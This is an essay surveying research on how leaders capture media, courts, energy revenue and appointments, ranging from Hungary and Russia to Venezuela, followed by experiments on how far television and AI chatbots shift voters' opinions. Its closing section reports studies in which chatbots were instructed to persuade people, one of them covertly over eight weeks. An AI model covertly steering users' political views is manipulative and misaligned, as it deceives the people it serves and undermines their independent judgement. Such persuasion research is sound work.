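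The collapse also hurt the left-wing daily *Népszava*, a critic of Orbán. Mediaworks, which printed and distributed the paper, cancelled the contract over unpaid bills of 342 million forints (about €960,000). The print edition stopped, according to a July 2026 article on the Armenian site mitk.am. The Ukrainian outlet European Pravda (2026) reports that *Népszabadság* returned in October as a website and a weekly, ten years after it closed, with money from four businessmen.

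The public broadcaster survived and passed to the new government. Magyar had promised to suspend state news until it could be objective, and a new media law took effect in July. Origo's *Csoportos létszámleépítést jelentettek be a közmédiánál* (2026) reports that one of the broadcaster's two top executives then lost her post and the other resigned. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) argues that the reform formally guarantees independence but centralises control.

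On 3 August the broadcaster announced a new chief editor for M1. Magyar commented on social media that he did not think so, and by the next morning the appointment had been cancelled, according to an August article on mitk.am. In November management agreed to cut 108 jobs. Világgazdaság's *Elkezdődött* (2026) repeats an unnamed source's claim that the new managers keep a list of people barred from appearing on air. *Világgazdaság* belongs to Mediaworks and has reasons to want such claims believed, but Magyar's comment was public.

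Poland's new government also inherited both the public broadcaster and the means of controlling it. President Duda could veto any new media law, so in December 2023 the culture minister used ordinary company law to dismiss the heads of public television and radio. When Duda vetoed funding for the broadcasters, the minister put them into liquidation. Lawyers who had opposed Law and Justice disagreed over whether this was legal. According to *Wspólna sprawa*, in the Polish trade magazine *Press*, recovering captured media has gone almost as slowly in Budapest as in Warsaw.

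### Did capture fail, or only delay defeat?

Lupa.cz's *Nový maďarský premiér hodlá pozastavit zpravodajství státních médií* reports that Magyar believes Fidesz would have won less than 10 per cent of the vote without its media. He offered no evidence, and the claim is hard to believe because Fidesz won 53 per cent in 2010, before it captured anything. Orbán won three elections after the capture began, which fits the idea that the capture delayed his defeat. But the electoral system and a divided opposition could also explain much of those victories, and by 2026 Fidesz faced a single strong challenger.

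Loyal television had also become easier to bypass, as it had in Russia. Money and ownership kept the captured outlets obedient, but voters could get their news elsewhere. Magyar became famous in February 2024 through a long interview on Partizán, a political YouTube channel, and then campaigned through social media and constant visits to small towns.

*When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* examines 105 elections since 1990 in which leaders who had weakened democracy sought re-election. They lost more often when voters could easily recognise their actions as undemocratic. The number of institutions they had damaged made no consistent difference. This suggests that a leader would risk less by using quiet methods, such as advertising contracts, than by closing a channel. However, voters learn of undemocratic actions partly through free media, so their ability to recognise them may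 depend on how much of the media the leader has captured.

A lost election removes a leader only if other institutions enforce the result. Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the national assembly in 2015, and the supreme court then stripped the assembly of its powers. In 2024 the electoral authority declared Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, the winner without publishing results for each polling station. The opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed that he had lost heavily. He stayed in office until American forces seized him in January 2026. Control of television may help a leader win votes, but Maduro kept power after losing the election because he controlled the courts, the electoral authority and the army.

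### Which institutions weaken first

*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) examines whether institutions weakened in a common order across all 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy declined substantially. It sorts 31 of V-Dem's expert-scored indicators into three groups: horizontal accountability (courts and legislatures), diagonal accountability (the media and civil society) and vertical accountability (elections and parties).

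Their method compares the indicators in pairs. If press freedom scores higher than judicial independence in more than half of the situations observed during the episodes, they infer that press freedom declines later. Each indicator's final score is the number of others that outlast it minus the number it outlasts, so a high score means an early decline. If 20 others outlast an indicator and it outlasts 5, it scores 15.

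On average, courts and legislatures weakened first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. The revised version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), finds the same order in 63 episodes up to 2022. The media weakened later in episodes since 1994 than in earlier ones, but relatively early in countries with long democratic experience, perhaps because courts there are harder to attack.

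The four countries fit this order only roughly. Chávez moved against congress and the courts years before he moved against the television channel RCTV. Law and Justice started with the constitutional court but took over public television within weeks. In Turkey, the pressure on media owners began before the main changes to the courts. In Russia, Putin moved against television and the upper house of parliament in the same summer. The averages also hide differences within each group of indicators. Harassment of journalists was among the first indicators to worsen, well before the range of views in the media narrowed.

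The method compares levels rather than dates, so if a country's courts were always weaker than its elections, the courts would appear to have declined first even if both fell in the same year. In the eight countries that declined most between 2010 and 2020, governments usually attacked the media, universities and civil society before they changed formal institutions, according to another comparison that Sato and colleagues cite.

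Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 episodes and survived in seven. Institutions declined in a very similar order in both groups, but the legislature's power to investigate and the independence of the electoral authority tended to decline earlier where democracy broke down. Venezuela fits that pattern. Seven cases of survival are too few to show that protecting these institutions would have saved democracy in the others.

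### How dictators concentrate power

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz study a later stage in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). Their data cover 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. For each year, they use eight indicators of how far power belongs to the leader personally rather than to a party or an army. These include whether the leader controls the security police, chooses the party's top committee, promotes officers for loyalty and has created a private armed force. A statistical model combines the indicators into one score.

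They find that leaders gain more personal power when the group that brought them to office was already divided. A leader needs the support of only some factions, and each faction fears that another will accept worse terms. Fujimori's spy chief had the same advantage over Peru's opposition legislators. A disciplined party can bargain as one and keep more power for itself. Highly personal dictatorships are more likely than other dictatorships to fall violently and less likely to give way to democracy when they fall.

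None of the eight indicators concerns television or energy, so the data can't show whether controlling a broadcaster helps a leader gain personal power. They do suggest that armed force and appointments deserve as much attention. The data also leave out democracies, so they don't cover most of Orbán's and Law and Justice's methods.

### The countries where no one captured anything

Researchers study Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela because capture happened there, which makes it hard to learn from these countries whether capture helps leaders win elections. Suppose that 20 elected leaders capture national television and 14 of them win the next election, while 80 leave television alone and 56 of them win. Both groups win 70 per cent of the time, so capture makes no visible difference. Case studies of capture leave out the second group, so readers can't make this comparison from them.

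Even a difference between the groups could mislead. If only 40 of the 80 had won, capture would seem to add 20 percentage points to a leader's chance of winning. But popular leaders may find it easier to capture television, as Putin did, and they would have won more often anyway. Choosing cases by how long the leader lasted causes another error because it leaves out people like Silvio Berlusconi, who narrowly lost the 2006 election even though he owned Italy's three largest private channels and, as prime minister, had influence over the state ones.

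The V-Dem study of sequences has a similar gap. It includes a country only after a substantial decline, so it leaves out attempts that courts or voters stopped early. Its finding that 62 of 69 episodes ended in breakdown therefore doesn't show that nine in ten attempts succeed.

van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, tries to fill the gap. The study takes 50 episodes in which an elected government weakened democracy and matches them with real countries that had similar institutions in the years before but did not decline. Each of 21 comparisons lets one feature differ and keeps the others as similar as possible. Lower ideological polarisation, meaning less distance between the political camps, consistently made a decline less likely to begin. No single formal institution had a comparable effect, whether a court, a legislature or the legal protection of civil society.

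Such institutions may still be useful, since they may work only in combination. Some of the matched countries may also have stayed democratic because nobody tried to undermine them. Van Lit compares such a country to a driver who wears no seatbelt but has never had an accident. The study also covers only whether a decline begins, so it doesn't show whether a leader who has already started one gains more from controlling television, an oil company or the courts.

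## Statistical studies of energy revenue and appointed governors

Comparisons of whole countries reveal little about what a leader gains from any one institution. Other researchers have studied two of the classic levers separately. Some used records of oil income from more than 160 countries to examine whether rulers hold on to power more easily when the state's money doesn't come from taxpayers. Others used the careers of Russia's regional governors to examine what the Kremlin gained and lost by choosing them.

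### Revenue without taxpayers

A government that lives on taxes needs some cooperation from the people who pay them. They can hide income, send money abroad or stop working, and they may demand a say in how the country is run in return for paying. Suppose a government needs $100 billion a year and angry taxpayers could withhold 40 per cent of what they owe. If all the money comes from taxes, the government could lose $40 billion, so it has good reason to offer taxpayers something. If $80 billion comes from oil and only $20 billion from taxes, it could lose only $8 billion.

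*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) summarises the usual theory that a ruler uses oil rents, the income left after production costs, both to lower taxes and to spend more on patronage (jobs, contracts and favours for supporters). Many studies measure a ruler's dependence on oil by oil's share of the budget, which captures only the effect on taxes. If oil revenue and tax revenue both double, the share stays the same, but the ruler has twice as much oil money to hand out.

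There is some evidence that governments with energy revenue neglect taxation. Masi and colleagues (2024, *World Development*) found that rents from geographically concentrated resources such as oil reduce a state's capacity to raise taxes. The effect disappears in countries whose institutions restrain the executive. Oil money may therefore give more freedom to a leader who has already weakened the courts and parliament.

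### Does oil prevent democracy?

Ross (2013) reviews this research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. But countries that depend on oil differ from others in many ways. A country with few other industries, for example, depends on oil partly because it is poor, and whatever kept it poor may also have kept it undemocratic.

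Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. They collected data on 163 countries, some of it going back to 1800, and measured democracy by the Polity score, an index of political institutions that they rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Their statistical model controls for permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and for changes that affect the whole world in a given year. If oil harms democracy, a country's score should worsen when its oil income is high. They found no such effect. An extra $1,000 of oil income per person was associated with a score about a twentieth of a point higher the following year.

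They also plotted the history of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight of them, democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher. In 19 it tended to be stronger, and in 26 there was no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and objected that most of it comes from a time when oil hardly mattered. No country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in a year (in 2007 dollars) until 1918. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. They therefore split the data around 1980 and compared how often countries became democratic.

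| Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, without oil | With oil (over $100 per person) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If these rates stayed constant for the 22 years of the later period, a dictatorship without oil would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic, and one with oil would have a 29 per cent chance. For countries producing more than $500 worth of oil per person, the yearly chance after 1980 was 0.74 per cent.

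This also explains why the 53 histories were misleading. Many oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, so each seems unharmed when compared with its own past. But countries without oil democratized further and faster. Andersen and Ross found the same result when they followed a fixed group of 11 countries that were already producing oil in 1960 and 107 that were not, so the gap doesn't come from countries starting or stopping oil production.

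The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In one model, a rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers the democracy score over five years by 1 point if the break between periods is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. Even on the more favourable assumptions, oil accounts for only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores over time within authoritarian oil-producing countries.

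Other events after 1980 may also have affected countries without oil. For example, the Soviet Union's loss of control over eastern Europe freed several countries that happened to produce little oil. The models account for the spread of democracy within a region, which should remove part of this effect but perhaps not all. Andersen and Ross reply that it is hard to think of a hidden cause that would make countries with and without oil diverge at that time, and they offer their own explanation.

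### Who gets the money

Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. They owned or controlled the local producers and most of the shipping and marketing. During the 1970s, nearly all the oil exporters in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

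The figures for 1940 to 1980 show no sign that oil kept dictators in power, even though many countries already produced a lot of it in the 1950s and 1960s. This is the best statistical evidence that control over the income matters more than having the resource. It is indirect, though, because oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so governments were getting a larger share of a much larger sum. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. They did not test it country by country, because the transfer of control often took five or ten years and had no single date. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare countries that had similar amounts of oil and went through the same price rises, but differed in who owned the oil.

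Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal make the argument about ownership more directly in *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), a book on the Soviet successor states. Andersen and Ross describe their argument as being that oil wealth does harm only when the government dominates the industry. Russia fits in one respect, since the state's takeover of Yukos ended Khodorkovsky's funding of opposition candidates.

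But legal ownership can be a poor guide to control. A study that recorded only who held the shares would miss Putin's takeover of Gazprom and Chávez's of PDVSA, because the state was already the largest shareholder in both. It would also miss governments that left foreign companies in place in the 1970s but negotiated a much larger share of the profits. According to Andersen and Ross, owning the company as well gives a ruler more control over who receives patronage and makes it easier to keep the payments secret.

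These findings apply to only some of the leaders who have captured energy companies. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil income makes dictatorships less likely to become democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. The statistics therefore support the idea that oil money helps an authoritarian ruler stay in power, but they do not show that it helps an elected leader become authoritarian, although the history of Venezuela might suggest that it does.

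### Keeping a governor's job

When Putin ended elections for governor in 2004, supporters argued that governors would have time to run their regions. Moscow's mayor, Yuri Luzhkov, said a governor should be a manager first and a politician second. The government later drew up official measures of governors' performance, as many as 319 in 2010. Since the president decided who stayed, researchers could check what kind of performance he rewarded.

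Reuter and Robertson (2012), in *Subnational Appointments in Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that a regime that has to win elections will choose loyal officials who can help it win, even over people who are better at making policy. In a new dataset on Russian governors, they found that governors were more likely to keep their jobs when the ruling party, United Russia, did well in regional elections.

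In *Political Loyalty vs Economic Performance*, Rochlitz (2016) studied 160 governors in 81 regions between 2005 and 2012. He recorded whether the president kept or dismissed each governor each year, then estimated how the chance of staying depended on United Russia's lead over the next party, the region's average growth since the governor took office, and other conditions. The table compares weak results with strong ones, with everything else at its average.

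| Measure | Chance of keeping the job that year, weak result | Strong result |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia's lead in regional elections | 81.1% (lead of 10.9 points) | 96.9% (52.3 points) |
| United Russia's lead in elections to the Duma | 75.2% (12.5 points) | 94.7% (60.7 points) |
| Average economic growth | 93.3% (1.2% a year) | 82.2% (8.8% a year) |

A governor with the weak regional result every year would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting five years, against 85 per cent for one with the strong result. Popular governors also kept their jobs more often. But votes still mattered when Rochlitz compared governors with similar approval ratings, so the Kremlin was apparently rewarding the ability to get people to vote for its party, not just popularity.

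Employers were one of the main ways governors got those votes. Rochlitz counted how many people in each region lived in the 335 "monotowns", places built in Soviet times around a single large company. Someone who loses a job there may have no other employer, and may also lose housing or a kindergarten place. The companies in turn often need subsidies from the governor. In October 2011 the mayor of Novokuznetsk, an industrial city in Siberia, told a meeting of company directors to get their workers to vote for United Russia, and said the governor had already gathered a team to prepare for the election. Rochlitz found that votes affected a governor's survival most in regions where many people lived in such towns.

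None of this proves that election results caused the president's decisions. A governor on good terms with Moscow might both receive more federal money before an election and be safer from dismissal. The official results also include fraud, so some governors may have kept their jobs by inventing votes. The Kremlin may not have cared much whether the votes were real, as long as the result looked convincing and nobody protested.

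### The price of economic growth

Rochlitz's finding on growth is more surprising than his finding on votes, because it suggests that governors lost their jobs for doing well. Most studies of China, by contrast, found that regional officials were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew. Rochlitz suggests that the Chinese Communist Party could reward officials for growth because it did not have to win regional or national elections.

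He thinks it unlikely that the Kremlin feared successful governors would become rivals, since almost none of them had national ambitions. He sees the penalty as an unintended result of the need for votes. A governor who subsidizes an inefficient factory to keep it open also keeps a workforce that is easy to pressure. One who lets it close and encourages new businesses may get faster growth but have less power over how people vote.

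That account fits his own estimates badly. If growth led to governors losing their jobs only because it lost them votes, the effect should shrink when he compares governors whose party did equally well. Instead, it became larger once he allowed for both election results and popularity. Part of the problem may be the measure of growth, which is an average since the governor took office, so someone who started during the boom before 2008 has a better record than someone appointed in the crisis. The model allows for the year and the governor's time in office, which should remove much of that difference. Growth in a single year, which depends less on when the governor started, had no statistically significant effect.

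Later research did not confirm the penalty. Reuter and Turovsky (2022), in *Vote Mobilization, Economic Performance and Gubernatorial Appointments in Russia*, extended the data to 2020. They again found that governors kept their jobs more often where the regime won more votes, whether in regional, Duma or presidential elections. High turnout also helped. Falling unemployment and rising investment seemed to improve a governor's chances, roughly the opposite of Rochlitz's result, but these effects disappeared in some versions of the analysis. It is safer to conclude that the Kremlin rewarded votes and did not consistently consider the economy.

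A governor judged only on votes has little reason to work on anything else, even without a penalty for growth. *Do Authoritarian Elections Help the Poor?* (Beazer and Reuter, 2019) makes this argument about Russian cities, where national leaders may overlook an appointed official's poor public services if the official still delivers votes in national elections.

### Did appointment bring in different people?

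In *The Political Economy of Russian Gubernatorial Election and Appointment*, Frye, Reuter and Buckley (2011) compared the biographies of all elected and appointed governors since 1991. Eight per cent of elected governors and 9 per cent of appointed ones had spent more of their careers in the armed forces, police or security services than anywhere else, although many observers had expected Putin to fill the governors' offices with former security officers. The two groups were also similar in age, ethnicity and most of their education and careers. Appointed governors were more likely to come from outside the region or straight from the federal bureaucracy, and to have a graduate degree or training in economics. Buckley, Frye and colleagues (2014) later published the research as a journal article.

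These are simple comparisons between two periods, so they can't separate the effect of appointment from everything else that changed in Russia after 2004. The Kremlin also left most of the elected governors in place at first, which makes the similarity less surprising. Between 2005 and 2007, 43 of them used a rule that let them ask the president to decide on their reappointment before their terms ended.

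Frye and colleagues point out that even the same person may govern differently when the president, rather than voters, decides who stays in office. The regional assembly could do very little to block the president's choice, because rejecting it three times led to new assembly elections.

### Taking over an appointment and losing the votes

The Kremlin wanted to use the political machines that governors had built, the networks of officials, employers and local allies who could bring out voters. United Russia was founded only in 2001 and had little organisation of its own in most regions. But the governors with the best machines were the least eager to share them. Rochlitz cites a 2013 study in which Reuter found that governors with stronger machines joined United Russia later than others.

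The political machines had grown out of elections. In the 1990s a governor without local support often lost, even with the president's backing. Frye and colleagues report that when Yeltsin allowed six regions to elect their governors in 1993, five of his appointees lost. Governors who survived such elections knew how to win votes, and the Kremlin could recruit them.

A governor sent from Moscow is loyal but lacks a local political machine. In a policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, Reuter reports that the share of governors with substantial work experience in their regions fell after 2005, though it was still above half in 2016. Of the eight governors appointed that year, four had worked directly with or under Putin and had no ties to their regions. Reuter cites studies showing that United Russia does better where the governor is popular and has strong local ties, and warns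 that replacing popular local politicians with bureaucrats can lose the party votes.

This evidence may also be confounded, because the Kremlin may send outsiders to regions where the local political machine has already failed. The party would do badly in those regions whoever was governor. A convincing study would have to compare how the party did under local and outside successors in similar regions where the previous governor left for an unrelated reason, such as illness.

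Putin may still have had good reason to choose outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a local boss adds 15 points to the ruling party's vote in four elections out of five but turns against the party in the fifth and takes 15 points away. The boss adds 9 points on average, more than an outsider who adds 5 every time. But if the fifth election comes during a crisis, when the president is unpopular and could lose, the outsider may be the better choice. Reuter similarly argues that someone whose career depends entirely on the president has more to lose if the regime falls than a governor with a local following, who might stay in office under the next one.

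However, the more officials a ruler appoints for loyalty, the less influence is left to take over. By 2015 two-thirds of Russia's large cities had replaced elected mayors with appointed managers, so fewer local politicians were learning to win real campaigns. Reuter thought the damage might not show until Putin's ratings fell. Turnout had already declined, and the regime relied increasingly on voters who depended on the state, especially in the countryside.

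Elections for governor returned in 2012, but the president's acting governors usually win easily, so Reuter still regards governors as appointed in practice. *Mind the Gap between the Governor and the People* (2023) describes them as answering to both the president and the voters, and argues that winning elections may make them more independent in the long run. Prosecutions have the opposite effect. In 2015 and 2016, prosecutors arrested four governors, six deputy governors and 16 mayors of large cities while they were in office. Reuter warns that arrests that seem random could weaken loyalty, because officials may conclude that supporting the president doesn't protect them.

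United Russia has lost many local political machines, but it has not yet suffered the electoral collapse that might follow. In the regional elections of September 2025, it fell below half in only two regional legislatures, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Kremlin Incumbents Sweep Russia's Regional Elections* (2025), and the governors it backed won easily. By then the state had closed most independent media and kept serious rivals off the ballot, so governors needed less skill to win. A governor's performance still made some difference. In Kamchatka, in the Far East, residents criticised the governor's handling of a large earthquake in July, and his vote fell from 80.5 per cent five years earlier to 63 per cent.

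## Experiments on how far television and chatbots move voters

Russia's governors delivered votes through employers and local officials, while television reaches voters directly. Researchers can measure television's effects unusually well because distance weakens broadcast signals and hills block them, so two similar towns may receive different channels for nearly random reasons unrelated to their politics. Social scientists call this kind of comparison a natural experiment. With chatbots, researchers can go further and randomly assign people to different chatbots.

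### NTV and the election of 1999

In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya studied Russia's December 1999 parliamentary election, which took place sixteen months before Gazprom took over NTV. NTV was then the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of Russians could receive it. It used transmitters that the Soviet state had built for an educational channel, so their locations had little to do with the politics of 1999.

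NTV opposed Unity, a party the Kremlin had created a few months earlier. It supported Unity's main rival, OVR, and two liberal parties, SPS and Yabloko. Enikolopov and colleagues estimate that NTV reduced Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Unity won 23 per cent nationally, one point behind the Communists, so it would probably have come first without NTV.

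The table compares the half of Russia's sub-regions where NTV was most available with the other half, before any statistical adjustment.

| | Low availability of NTV | High availability of NTV |
|---|---|---|
| Average population | 31,000 | 74,000 |
| Government's party, 1995 | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Government's party (Unity), 1999 | 30.4% | 25.6% |
| Yabloko, 1995 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Yabloko, 1999 | 2.5% | 4.1% |
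| Turnout, 1995 | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Turnout, 1999 | 58.3% | 55.1% |

In 1995, when NTV's audience was still negligible, the government's party did equally well in the half of places where more people could receive the channel and in the other half. In 1999, Unity was 4.8 points weaker in the half with better reception. But Yabloko was already stronger there in 1995, and most of the turnout gap already existed. Places with good reception were also larger and had less unemployment and more crime.

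Enikolopov and colleagues therefore adjust for differences like these and compare places within the same region. Most governors actively backed either Unity or OVR, so a comparison across regions would partly measure the governors' influence. Enikolopov and colleagues report that ignoring regional differences would double the estimated effect on Unity, OVR and SPS.

The change in an area's vote depends on how many people watch a channel as well as on how persuasive it is. To separate the two, they calculate a persuasion rate. For a party that the channel attacks,

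z = z₀(1 − ef).

Here z₀ is the share of adults who would vote for the party if nobody watched the channel, and z is the share who actually vote for it. e is the share who watch, and f is the persuasion rate, the fraction of the party's supporters who abandon it if they watch. In an invented example, 30 per cent would vote for the party if nobody watched, half of them watch, and a fifth of those who watch abandon the party. Its share falls to 30 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or 27 per cent. It would fall by the same 3 points if only a tenth watched and all of them abandoned the party.

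As a separate check, Enikolopov and colleagues used a survey that asked people a month before the election how they meant to vote, and afterwards how they had voted. Among people with the same intentions, NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition, which helps answer the objection that opposition supporters simply preferred NTV. Many people changed their minds in that month. Unity was the choice of 11 per cent of those who stated an intention, but 28 per cent of voters later said they had voted for it. The check is incomplete because the survey recorded a voting intention for only two-thirds of its 1,148 respondents, and because two people who both leaned towards Unity may not have been equally sure.

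Another test is whether NTV's coverage in 1999 predicts votes cast in 1995, which it couldn't have caused. It doesn't in survey data, but that test covers only 552 people in 38 sub-regions, and its estimate for the government's party is 9 points with a standard error of 16, so it could easily miss a real difference between the areas. The official results for 1995 are better evidence.

The finding on turnout is the least certain. When Enikolopov and colleagues compare surveys from 1995 and 1999, NTV appears to have raised turnout, but in the official results it lowered turnout. The size of the effect on Unity is also uncertain. An earlier version of *Media and Political Persuasion* put Unity's loss at only 2.5 points. NTV hurt Unity in all these estimates. Voters had known the party for only a few months, so they were probably easier to sway than lifelong supporters would have been.

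In 1999, Unity and OVR together did 3.8 points worse where NTV was widely available than elsewhere. By the 2003 election, Gazprom owned NTV and the two parties had merged to form United Russia, which still did 2.6 points worse in the places where NTV had been widely available in 1999. These figures are unadjusted, but they suggest either that NTV's earlier coverage had a lasting influence or that some of the gap was never due to television.

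### What happened when RCTV closed

Knight and Tribin (2019), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, studied the loss of RCTV, an opposition television channel in Venezuela. After a state channel replaced it in May 2007, people in and around Caracas and Valencia could still receive another opposition channel, Globovisión, with an ordinary aerial. The rest of the country had no opposition television left on the air.

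Knight and Tribin calculated Globovisión's signal strength in each municipality from its tower locations and the terrain. They combined this with audience ratings, annual opinion surveys and results from five national votes between 2004 and 2012. The new channel attracted far fewer viewers than RCTV had, while Globovisión's audience grew. Chávez's approval and his vote then fell in municipalities that could receive Globovisión, relative to those that could not. Knight and Tribin estimate that closing both RCTV and Globovisión would have significantly raised his support in those municipalities.

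Globovisión's signal covered two big metropolitan areas, Caracas and Valencia, so anything else that turned city people against Chávez in 2007 could have produced the same pattern. Knight and Tribin get similar results when they compare only places close to the two cities. They also find that the change began in 2007 and that growing internet use does not explain it. These checks make another cause less likely, but they can't rule out an event that affected only those two cities that year.

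The gap between the two groups of municipalities shrank over time. Knight and Tribin argue that this happened because people without opposition television learned that the remaining channels hid bad news and began to take this into account. This was easier to learn and adjust for because the closure had been so obvious.

A study by Kronick and Marshall seems to contradict Knight and Tribin's. RCTV returned on cable later in 2007, and Kronick and Marshall compared neighbourhoods with and without cable. Chávez did worse in those without it, where people had lost RCTV, apparently because they punished him for closing the channel. Both studies suggest that the closure reduced his support in some places. Knight and Tribin think both results can be right, since the studies compare different places and capture different reactions. Losing a popular channel may anger its viewers, and those who switch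 to another critical channel may turn further against the government.

Viewers of the channels that stayed open could also avoid some propaganda by switching off. The government could interrupt every broadcaster without notice to show its own programmes, known as *cadenas*. Knight and Tribin (2016), in *The Limits of Propaganda*, found that ratings during these interruptions fell mainly among people watching the news on opposition channels, who were the viewers the government most needed to persuade.

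### Radio in Germany and the internet in Beijing

Control of German radio passed from a democratic government to a dictatorship within a few years, so researchers can compare its effect on voters under each. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse reception. While the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, radio campaigned for the Nazis, and by the last competitive election that March, their support was growing faster where people could listen.

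The effect of later broadcasts depended on what listeners already believed. Antisemitic propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but to fewer where antisemitism had historically been weak. A broadcaster can't avoid this because it sends everyone the same message, but a chatbot could give each person a different argument.

Uncensored information also has limited effect if people don't look for it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged them with paid quizzes about stories in foreign media, students began to read it and kept doing so after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge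 and political attitudes then changed substantially, but they passed on only a little of what they had learned to other students.

The Beijing students had grown up with censorship, whereas RCTV's viewers had lost a channel they watched every day. This may be why many Venezuelans switched to Globovisión while the students made little use of their new access. A government that censors a subject for years may therefore face less resistance than one that suddenly removes a familiar source.

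### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Political advertising moves few votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on recent experiments, puts a realistic estimate of its effect at less than one percentage point. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

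Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

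The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Others were either the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people or professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

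| Human persuaders | Average change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters studied their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written at any point. This made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters.

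The restricted AI also made only 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

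Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. Two points is still a large effect for a single conversation compared with an advertisement, but the study measured agreement with a policy rather than votes.

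### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, unlike someone who asks an assistant for help with a spreadsheet. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to normal use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

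The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. That conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. If the effect faded as fast as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 3 of the 21 points would remain some months later.

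The covert chatbot may have failed because its arguments were unconvincing or because people rarely discussed economic policy with it. An average over everyone in the group can't show which. If the subject rarely came up, a chatbot that steered conversations towards politics might have had more effect, though users would have been more likely to notice.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models changed people's opinions when instructed to argue for one side, but that their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect. This is somewhat reassuring about the political leanings that models pick up in training, but less so about an owner who deliberately instructs a model to take a side.

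### Getting people to listen

The persuasion rate formula helps explain why such strong experimental results have not shown up in elections. An openly persuasive chatbot has a high persuasion rate, f, but exposure, e, is tiny if hardly anyone will talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between receiving a message and accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports their estimate that a chatbot campaign costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, against $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform elections.

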